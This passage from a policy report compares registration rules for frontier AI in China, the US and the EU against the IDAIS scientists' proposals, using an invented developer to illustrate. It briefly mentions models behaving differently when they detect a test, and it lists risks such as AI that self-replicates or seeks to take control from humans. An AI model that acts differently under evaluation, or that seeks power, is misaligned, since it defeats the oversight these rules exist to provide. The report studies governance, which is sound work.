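The worry about acting alone is widespread. Baker and colleagues accept that a state may refuse to limit its AI development if it can't trust others to do the same, since it could weaken its own industry and still face the danger from abroad. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, wondered whether China would pause too. But Vance was talking about a pause, whereas a domestic register neither slows Larkfield down nor gives China any information. The objection is therefore weak against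 registers, though it is strong against declarations.

States could also limit what they reveal. Baker and colleagues consider the ownership and location of chips much less sensitive than the details of how companies use them, including the models themselves. Two governments might begin by exchanging lists of large data centres on the same day, and add training runs once they could check them.

Dong argues that states can cooperate before they trust each other, contrary to sceptics who say they must rebuild trust first. Cold War arms control went ahead without trust because seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections meant that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions. Dong therefore wants Chinese, American and other scientists to build the technical means of verification now, while there is little trust between their governments.

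The Venice signatories also wanted international funds for safety and verification research to grow to a "significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The version in Gardels sets the target at a third. Baker and colleagues argue that the research is urgent because a serious AI incident might lead to rapid cooperation between states, as the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. Governments would then have to work with whatever methods researchers had already tested.

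Dong warns that arms control is only a limited guide, because AI models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. This is a serious problem for verifying that a model is safe, but less so for verifying a declared training run, because the number of operations that Larkfield's chips performed does not depend on whether the model detects a check.

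## How China's government received the proposal

Chinese officials heard the scientists' recommendations in person at least twice, in March 2024 and July 2025. China was already registering algorithms and AI services at that time, and in October 2026 it began registering exports of AI technology. None of these registration requirements applies to training runs. The official text closest to the Beijing clause is a sentence in guidelines that have no legal force.

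### The meetings with officials

On the second day of the Beijing dialogue, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.ai. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the red lines, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". This is the organisers' account, and it doesn't name any official or ministry. It describes a discussion of existential risk and international cooperation, not registration. An official could like the idea of banning AI that copies itself and have no opinion on registering training runs.

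Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* took the officials' attendance as a sign of tacit government support. This inference is weak because the local host was BAAI, a partly state-funded laboratory whose events officials had reason to attend anyway.

There seems to be no public Chinese record of the meeting, but there is one of a related seminar on AI governance two weeks later, on 24 March 2024. The speakers included Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who had taken part in the dialogue, and Ya-Qin Zhang, one of its founders. The Development Research Center of the State Council, China's cabinet, hosted the seminar, and Zhang Shunxi, a deputy head of the centre, chaired the discussion. According to the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), Xue said that companies don't know what worries the government most,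 that the government doesn't know what risks the technology may bring, and that sometimes the two sides share the same ignorance. Registration was meant to solve this problem, so at least one senior official heard the problem described by someone who had just discussed it with the other scientists.

The second briefing followed the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025. The organisers' page, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, reports that the scientists presented their statement to senior officials and technology executives, again without naming them. Concordia AI names two officials who met Geoffrey Hinton that week. Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the 24-person Politburo, received Hinton, Andrew Yao and two American technology executives. Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, met Hinton separately.

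Official summaries of both meetings consist mostly of general remarks about balancing development and safety, and they don't identify the risks discussed. These meetings may not have been the briefing that the organisers describe. Even if they were, registration was not among the main requests of the Shanghai statement.

### Filing an algorithm, then a service

China's oldest register of this kind is for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news feed or shopping app. Since March 2022, a company has had to file such an algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The filing is due within ten working days of launch and must include the type of algorithm and a self-assessment.

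China put generative AI under stricter rules in August 2023. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional company, trains its 400-billion-parameter model in China and wants to offer it as a chatbot.

1. Larkfield trains the model. It files nothing, because the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.
2. It carries out a security assessment. Technical requirements from 2024 call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, most of them about content, such as threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and false information.
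3. It files the results and other documents through the local office of the CAC.
4. Once the filing is complete, it launches the chatbot and displays the model's name and filing number.
5. Penrow, the invented software firm, builds a public health app that calls Larkfield's model over the internet. Penrow only has to register the app with its local office.

The Chinese word for step 3, *bei'an*, suggests that a company only notifies the authorities, but in practice the step works more like a licence, since Larkfield can't launch the chatbot until the CAC has accepted the filing. Compliance Week, a trade publication, calls the system an intrusive gate. China therefore already demands more for a public chatbot than the IDAIS signatories did when they asked for registration. But a small firm has to file even a weak public chatbot, while Larkfield would not have to file its far larger model if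 it kept it for internal use.

Filings of generative AI services in China rose by two thirds in the first ten months of 2026, and local registrations more than doubled. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services and 955 locally registered applications by 31 October 2026. The figures were 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, and 988 and 598 at the end of June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest batch of 133 filings includes three services that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion. The regulator separates these by how people use them rather than by how capable the models are.

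Local governments also treat filing as a way to promote industry. In July 2024 Beijing opened the country's first physical registration centre for algorithms. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Launches First Algorithm Registration Center, Strengthening AI and Data Regulation*, the centre helps companies with filing documents for large language models and offers technical support and help with transactions. In *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), the Beijing Municipal Government celebrated having more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total. The IDAIS signatories wanted a register so that governments could watch a small number of dangerous models, whereas city officials want more models to be filed.

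The government could bring this system closer to the proposal with few changes. Compliance Week argues that it could extend the assessment from content to capabilities without a new legal theory. It would need standards that define what triggers a review and what evidence a developer must file, for example on the model's hacking skills or its ability to act alone. Regulators already collect information on the sources of training data. But the assessment would still cover only models offered to the public unless the government also dropped the exemption for internal models.

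### Registration before export

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export freely. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that the restricted group could include models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. This trigger is much more like the one in the Beijing clause, which also joined a measure of size and a measure of capability with "or", though it measured size by training compute.

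The list was a draft, open for comment until 15 November, but the duty to register took effect at once. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. The requirement also covers exports already under way. The company enters its own details and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. The ministry's summary of the form does not mention training compute or safety tests.

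Registration is temporary here. Once the revised list takes effect, companies will need a licence to export restricted technologies and won't be able to export banned ones. Opponents of model registers fear this progression from registration to licensing and bans, although here the government announced both steps together.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to training compute. If the ministries count all of a model's parameters, a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion could reach the threshold even if it took much less compute to train than Larkfield's model, which has 400 billion. Larkfield's model would be on the list only if the ministries judged its capabilities to be world-leading.

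The official reasons sound much like the scientists' own. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson spoke of preventing technology from escaping control or spreading improperly, and of keeping AI under human control. The proposed rules would ban the export of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and restrict the export of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. But the spokesperson also mentioned attacks on the state's sensitive systems and other major economies' export controls. Chan places the proposed rules in the technology race with the United States, even though the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety at the time.

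AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the proposal excludes access through programming interfaces, so foreign customers can still use Chinese models over the internet. The proposal also exempts technology that is already public, and the spokesperson promised automatic licences for new open-weight releases, so that a company could publish almost as soon as it had reported. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster and quoted in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

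The government may therefore learn of an important open release before it happens, which is part of what the Oxford signatories wanted. They also wanted copies and derivatives to be registered. That would be an enormous task for Alibaba's Qwen models, which have more than 100,000 derivatives on a single website, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

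| Duty | Trigger | What the government learns | Does it record Larkfield's training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing clause (proposed) | Compute or capability above a threshold | Not specified | Yes |
| Algorithm filing | A service that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Type of algorithm, use, self-assessment | No |
| Generative AI filing | The same, for generative services | Sources of training data, results of content tests | No, though the model appears if Larkfield offers it to the public |
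| Local registration | An application that calls a filed model | The application and the model it uses | No |
| Export registration | Transfer or licensing abroad of a listed technology | Recipient, destination, purpose, price | No |

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Chinese academics often advise high-level leaders, so a signatory can bring an idea to the government without any formal IDAIS briefing. The clearest example is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its members launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. The people the association brought to prominence include Andrew Yao, Xue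 Lan and Fu Ying, all of whom have signed IDAIS statements. Its members include BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both of which have been local partners of the dialogues.

The association has no power to register AI models. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, and that it does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Its exact relationship to the state was unclear until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng, head of a centre at China's economic planning agency, said publicly that the members had founded it "with the support of the government". Tsinghua University, where it has its address, lists the association's tasks as research on evaluating frontier AI, safety standards and international dialogue.

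Singer and colleagues regard the association as a victory for experts who had warned of catastrophic risks for years. But they think the government backed it mainly because it wanted a role in international discussions. In mid-2025 they saw no sign that it had led to rigorous safety testing in China, where the signatories had not yet secured a domestic rule.

### Commitments by companies

In December 2024 an industry alliance led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published voluntary safety commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that 17 companies endorsed them. CnAISDA's members launched a revised version in July 2025. By then five more companies had signed, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE.

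In CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), companies promise to set up safety teams, have testers attack a model before its release, protect data and infrastructure, and study the risks of misuse. The fifth commitment, to disclose what a model does, its limits and the risks it may pose, comes closest to registration. But companies make these disclosures to the public, in documents such as service agreements. They do not promise to tell the government about a training run, and the framework sets no compute or capability threshold, so a company could keep all seven commitments without officials learning of its most advanced internal model.

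The revision did add a promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields", but it didn't say what these risks are. Concordia AI also found that CAICT's published examples of how companies keep the commitments were too generic to show what any one company does. The scientists' influence is easier to see at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a risk management framework with Concordia AI at the same conference. For dangers such as cyberattacks and self-replication, the framework has red lines and early-warning indicators, almost the same pair of terms that the Venice statement had used ten months earlier. The laboratory tested 18 leading models against them, but here too no government register resulted.

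### The sentence in the national framework

In September 2024, six months after the Beijing dialogue, the national standards committee for cybersecurity (TC260) published guidelines on AI risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*. The committee wrote that China should "register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems in specific industries. It expected registered systems to have safety protection from design to maintenance.

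TC260's sentence is much closer to the Beijing clause than the filing rules are. It used computing capacity and a kind of capability as triggers and, like the signatories, TC260 did not specify the threshold. Its list of future risks included AI that copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans, which overlaps with the red lines. However, TC260 wrote about "systems", not training runs, and put the sentence in a passage on managing applications. It also set no deadline or penalty.

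The scientists may have influenced this sentence. Ya-Qin Zhang said in the same month that Chinese policymakers had used the IDAIS statements as a reference. But the United States and the European Union had adopted compute thresholds by then, so the drafters also had well-known examples to copy. TC260 said the purpose was to carry out a 2023 Chinese government initiative on global AI governance. Without a drafter's account or an earlier version of the text, nobody can tell which of these influenced the sentence.

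What became of the idea is also uncertain. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes version 2.0 of the framework as a refinement of its principles, risk categories and technical measures. That description is too general to show whether the sentence survived. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that version 3.0 followed in September 2026 and covers AI agents and open-source models. The CAC's lists still use the old trigger of influence on public opinion.

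The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, contains many safety proposals. Concordia AI lists risk assessments, shared testing platforms, exchange of information about threats, tracing of misuse and emergency response, but not registration of frontier models. The plan's status is also uncertain, because the government issued it under the conference's name and did not say which ministries would carry it out.

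### Receptive, or only in words?

There is good evidence that China's leaders take the scientists' concerns seriously. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that systems in charge of their own training could exceed human control. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that countries must keep improving their measures against loss of control, and called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". MIRI, an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI, quotes the speech in its collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI picked the most encouraging passages, and none includes a call for registration.

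The other reading is that Beijing has adopted the language of safety while using its regulators mainly to control information. Enforcement supports this reading. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes that year's tougher enforcement to rules on labelling AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors, and Mills reports penalties against two apps for faulty labels. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) compares the approach to the censorship the party used to bring the internet under control. It cites a filing in which Zhipu AI warned investors that regulators might not always find it compliant. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the Beijing statement, but the rules that worry the company govern its models' output.

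A wish to keep valuable technology from rivals explains the export register better than either reading does, because registration is triggered by the appearance of a foreign buyer. The register has nothing to do with censorship. The ministry justified it partly by the danger of losing control of AI, but a government that feared a model's escape would want to know about the model during training, not only when a foreign buyer appears.

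Beijing could create a register of training runs without waiting for Washington. The regulator already has staff, forms and local offices, and only a few companies can afford such runs. One possible reason it hasn't done so is that officials can get the information by asking. Cheung and Wang report that the commerce ministry summoned Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI in 2026 to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Asking may be enough for companies that officials already know, but it doesn't solve the problem Xue described in 2024, when neither side knew what to ask or tell the other.

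Another explanation is that the government puts growth first. Yao's team writes that regulators once concentrated on algorithms and foundation models themselves but increasingly govern particular uses of AI. Registering models by compute would go against that trend. Testing fits it more easily, and *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) reported that the authorities had begun to build a national safety benchmark for large models, to deal with problems such as data leaks and false answers.

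Overall, the evidence suggests that the scientists' description of the danger reached the leadership, but that their proposal for a register had little effect on binding rules. This could still change. In May 2026, at a meeting held by China's supreme court, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of rules for open models. Ordinary models would require filing, frontier models would require security assessment and export controls, and the most sensitive models would have a limited open release or none. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports from November, describes plans for safety standards that apply from the time a company develops a system, and for legislation covering data, computing power and algorithms. A law on computing power could require developers to report large training runs, but the published plans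 don't specify whether it will.

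## How the United States and the European Union received the proposal

No official American or European reply to the IDAIS statements is known. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes meetings with senior Chinese officials but mentions no American or European response. The scientists presented their statement, including the request for registration, to policymakers in Venice. These may have included American or European officials, but the page does not name the governments represented.

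The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, cites the Oxford and Beijing statements in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) among those that "informed" later official negotiations. The report also lists model registration among the topics of dialogues like the ones that produced these statements. But the negotiations it refers to were between governments, so the report doesn't show that a legislature took anything from the statements.

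The United States and the EU adopted rules that resemble the proposal. The dates help show which of these rules the statements could have influenced.

### What the dates allow

President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report large training runs on 30 October 2023, and CHAI published the Oxford statement the next day. The scientists had met on 18–20 October, so one of them could have mentioned registration to an official before the order came out, but officials must have drafted most of the long, detailed text by then. The Oxford signatories described government visibility into AI risks as "currently missing", although the order required companies to provide some of it.

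The American order more plausibly influenced the proposal than the other way around. The order had a compute threshold and covered planned training, neither of which was in the Oxford clause. Both appeared in the Beijing clause less than five months later. The signatories may have taken them from the order, although researchers had been discussing compute thresholds before it.

In December 2023, three months before the Beijing meeting, European negotiators agreed on the AI Act, with its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Oxford statement had been public for more than five weeks by then, so the dates do not rule out its influence on the Act. But it contained no compute threshold, the part of the European rule that most resembles the later Beijing clause.

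Later laws could have drawn on the statements, and some signatories helped make policy. Cuéllar, who signed in Venice, co-led the expert group that advised California's governor on frontier models in 2024 and 2025. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Sebastian Hallensleben, another Venice signatory, chaired the joint AI committee of two European standards bodies. These roles gave the signatories access to policymakers, but there is little sign that they introduced the registration clause into this work. California did not create a register, and the EU's duty to notify was already law when work on the code began.

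### The reporting duty of 2023

The executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

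According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), the companies had to report:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it against attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm.

Until the government had written guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

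The duty applied above 10^26 operations until the department set its own technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic codes, the threshold was 10^23. Larkfield, the invented company, would not have had to report its run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The same run on mainly genetic data would have been 360 times the threshold.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report it, including its location and total computing power. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 chips of the kind Meta used for Llama 3.1, six times as many as Larkfield has. At 40% of its top speed, it would complete 10^26 operations in about a month. Larkfield's cluster is below the threshold but could do the same in about 25 weeks, so officials could not have found every large run from cluster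 reports alone. Still, this requirement matches the Oxford signatories' request for governments to monitor large data centres.

Foreign developers can rent American computers, so the order also required the department to propose a rule for cloud companies. These companies would have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. The report would name the customer and disclose the training run. A Chinese company could therefore have appeared in American records without filing anything itself.

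Although the order never called these duties "registration", they amounted to registration of both models and training runs. They gave the department the visibility that the Beijing signatories wanted, but this part of the order did not require a licence or let the department stop a training run or block a release.

### The quarterly rule that never took effect

The Commerce Department began by sending selected companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. On 11 September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The Venice dialogue had ended three days earlier, too late to have shaped the proposal. The Beijing statement came six months before the proposal, but the proposal carried out an order that predated the statement, and it used that order's threshold for models.

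Suppose Larkfield plans a larger run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, starting on 1 August. Under the proposed rule:

1. Larkfield sends an email to the department by 15 April, because each quarterly notice covers the next six months.
2. The department replies with questions about the training, security, ownership of the weights and test results.
3. Larkfield answers within 30 days. If the answers are incomplete, it has 14 days to correct them, and it has seven days to answer requests for clarification.
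4. Larkfield starts training on 1 August. It does not need approval.
5. It keeps reporting each quarter. Once it has no more runs or clusters to report, it confirms this for seven quarters and can then stop.

This is the most precise version of the Beijing idea that either the United States or the European Union has produced. Under it, officials would have learned about Larkfield's run more than three months before the run began. The first notice depended on compute alone, so Larkfield could not have avoided it by claiming the model was harmless. "Training" also included fine-tuning, although a small adaptation of an existing model would not come near 10^26 operations on its own.

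The department expected zero to 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is a small burden for a company that can afford such a training run. The replies would have been confidential, and the department asked for advice on how to store them because it considered them extremely sensitive.

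The rule's stated purposes were broader than safety. Officials wanted to know whether dangerous models could help foreign adversaries and whether the government should "stimulate development" of models for the defence industry. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was responsible for the rule, presented it as a contribution to national defence and American technological leadership. A government can evidently want a register of powerful models without sharing the scientists' worry that AI will escape human control.

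President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The proposed rule would have added section 702.7 to the Code of Federal Regulations, but *15 CFR Part 702* still ended at section 702.6 in 2026, so the rule is not in force. Grok-3, the first public model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP, came out the month after the revocation, so the reporting system ended just before it would have begun to cover models on the market.

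The US government could restore the reporting requirement without a new statute. The power to demand the information came from the Defense Production Act, so a president could order another survey as long as Congress keeps that Act in force.

### California: reports without a register

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law uses the same 10^26 threshold as the revoked federal order. Its stricter requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

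The California Legislature's bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, requires these large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of such risks from internal use of their models. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a transparency report, which, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, includes the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of risk assessments.

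After release, developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or sooner to an appropriate authority if someone's life is in immediate danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but that officials may share them with the federal government.

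None of this amounts to registration. A developer publishes its transparency report on its own website and does not enter the model in a state record. An official could compile a list of released models from a few companies' websites, but it would omit models in training. The summaries on internal use go somewhat further, because they may alert the state to a powerful model that a company has not released. But a company sends summaries only of assessments it has made, and the law does not require it to announce a training run.

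There is also little evidence that the scientists' statements inspired the law. The California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), names Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the source of the bill. None of them organised the dialogues. Cuéllar's work for the governor is a closer connection, but the law does not create a register, so it is weak evidence that the call for one had any effect.

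### New York: a register of companies

New York went further in the final version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster found in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law.

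The main addition is section 1428, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026). A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The developer must also pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of developers that have filed.

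This is effectively registration, and the statute uses the phrase "at the time of registration" in a passage about owners. But the register covers companies. The statement contains the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. It does not list models, training compute, data centres or test results.

If Larkfield's revenue passes $500 million and it trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, it files one statement. It does not have to update that statement if it trains four more models of that size over the next year, because renewal is required only every two years or when the ownership of the model or the reported information changes. The register would therefore list a telephone number for Larkfield but not show that it has five models.

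The revenue condition leaves another gap. A start-up with almost no sales could spend several billion dollars of investors' money on a training run without having to file a disclosure statement. It would still have to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report when it released the model. The signatories in Beijing tied registration to a model's compute or capability, so their proposal would have covered this company.

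It is unclear when a developer must file for its first frontier model. The ban covers developing a model, and the definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training and intends to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. But a frontier model is defined as one that "was trained" with that much compute. A cautious company would file before it started training, though another could argue that it had no frontier model until the run passed the threshold.

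The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a thousandth of the revenue of any company the duty covers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document. The Act gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete statement and no power to recall a model.

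The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) does require developers to give the office other information. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers normally send summaries of risks from internal use every three months. More importantly for registration, the office can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could try to use this power to ask for a list of models or notice of large training runs. A company might challenge such a rule in court, but New York has created an office that could keep a register like the one proposed in Beijing.

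The legislature does not mention IDAIS in its findings. It notes that leading developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily and that the public needs more consistent information. These reasons are enough to explain the law without any influence from IDAIS.

### Federal policy after the revocation

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order against state regulation and a March 2026 framework that recommends that Congress adopt a single federal approach. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act three months after the December order.

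The Justice Department also intervened in a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In early June 2026, members of both parties circulated a draft bill that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override certain state laws. Such a law could suspend New York's register before the office had much experience running it. The requirements in the federal rules would then determine whether governments gained or lost information.

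On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that brings back some federal oversight of frontier models, but only for developers that agree to it. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies were to develop the tests and a voluntary framework within 60 days.

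Larkfield could ask the government whether a model under development is above the threshold, but it would not have to. If the model is above it, Larkfield could give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. The process for setting the threshold is classified, so Larkfield might not be able to work out in advance whether its model qualifies.

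An earlier draft of the executive order reportedly allowed for up to 90 days of access. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House withdrew it on 21 May after the president reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies in competing with Chinese models. The dialogues were meant to reduce this kind of fear.

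The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It does not mention registration, which requires no permission, so this passage alone would not prevent Congress from creating a register. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order. But the new order does not restore the duty to report training runs.

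The arrangement is closer to the IDAIS London statement, adopted six weeks earlier, than to the Beijing one. Like the London signatories, the administration wanted models' cyber capabilities tested before release, but it left out the legal compact they had asked for. Given the timing, the London statement could have influenced the order, but neither the order nor the legal analyses of it mention the scientists.

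The US government does not rely on cooperation alone. Ten days after the order, it used export law against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although no federal law had required the company to register them.

### Notification in the European Union

The EU has a binding duty that comes close to model registration. It applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the danger that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate models individually.

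Like the Beijing clause, the European rule uses both compute and capability. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, so Larkfield would have to report its original model. Suppose the company commits its chips on 3 March to a nine-week run that starts on 10 March. It knows on 3 March that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, so it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, by 17 March, when training is one week in.

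Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the notice to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For Larkfield, an estimate of training compute and an explanation of the calculation might be enough. The Article doesn't require the location of the data centre or the results of safety tests. Other parts of the Act require the developer to keep detailed technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request.

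Larkfield can use the notice to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the strict category. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a new assessment after six months if it gives new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model that it discovers but was never notified about.

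The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A hospital could use the list to check whether a model is in the strict category, but Article 52 does not forbid the hospital from using unlisted models.

The duty applies only to models on the EU market, so a company that trains a model purely for internal use can fall outside it. Each entry is for a model, even when the developer gives notice during training. A developer that abandons a run before it knows that the model will pass the threshold has nothing to report, whereas the proposed American rule covered plans up to six months ahead.

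The EU has stronger powers after notification than any of the American laws provide. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. Article 93 allows it to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, a developer that ignores such a request or fails to notify can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on its market, the EU therefore has the powers that the Beijing signatories wanted.

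Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the Commission's guidance, gives 2 August 2025 as the start of the duty to notify and 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. In the year between, the Commission expected developers to cooperate informally with the AI Office. Shortly before enforcement began, the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to Article 52, so the two-week deadline and the published list remain.

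### The laws beside the Beijing clause

The table compares each law with the registration clause in the Beijing statement that IDAIS published.

| Measure and status | Models | Training runs | Threshold | Timing | Power to stop distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing clause (proposed March 2024) | Yes | Yes | Compute or capability, without figures | Not stated | Yes, as a purpose of registration |
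| US order of 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Yes | Yes, including planned runs | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological sequence data | Continuing reports | No |
| Commerce Department rule (proposed September 2024, not in force) | Yes, through follow-up questions | Yes | 10^26 FLOP | Every quarter, up to six months ahead | No |
| US order of 2026 (voluntary) | Only if the developer takes part | No | Cyber capability, set by a classified process | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not in the order; export law in some cases |
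| California's SB 53 (in force) | Public reports, but no state register | No | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | By the time of release | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Public reports; the state registers only the developer | No | 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in revenue | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | No |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Yes, if they come under the market rules | Only through the notice about the model | Advanced capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or knowing that the model will | Yes, on the EU market |

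## What governments have agreed with one another

In September 2024 the scientists presented the Venice statement to policymakers. It called on governments to make two commitments to one another: to adopt registration, overseen by an international body, and later to declare large training runs. By early December 2026 no governments were known to have made either commitment. Governments had signed declarations at four AI summits and set up a scientific panel at the United Nations, and the United States and China had agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

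The former heads of state in the Venice audience could take the idea to governments but had no authority to commit them to it. The meeting was well timed, though, falling between the second and third AI summits and two weeks before UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

### The four summits

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They called on developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, and left each country to decide what to require. The declaration created no register, duty to notify or threshold. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help to test new models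 before and after release, an arrangement that relied on the companies' cooperation.

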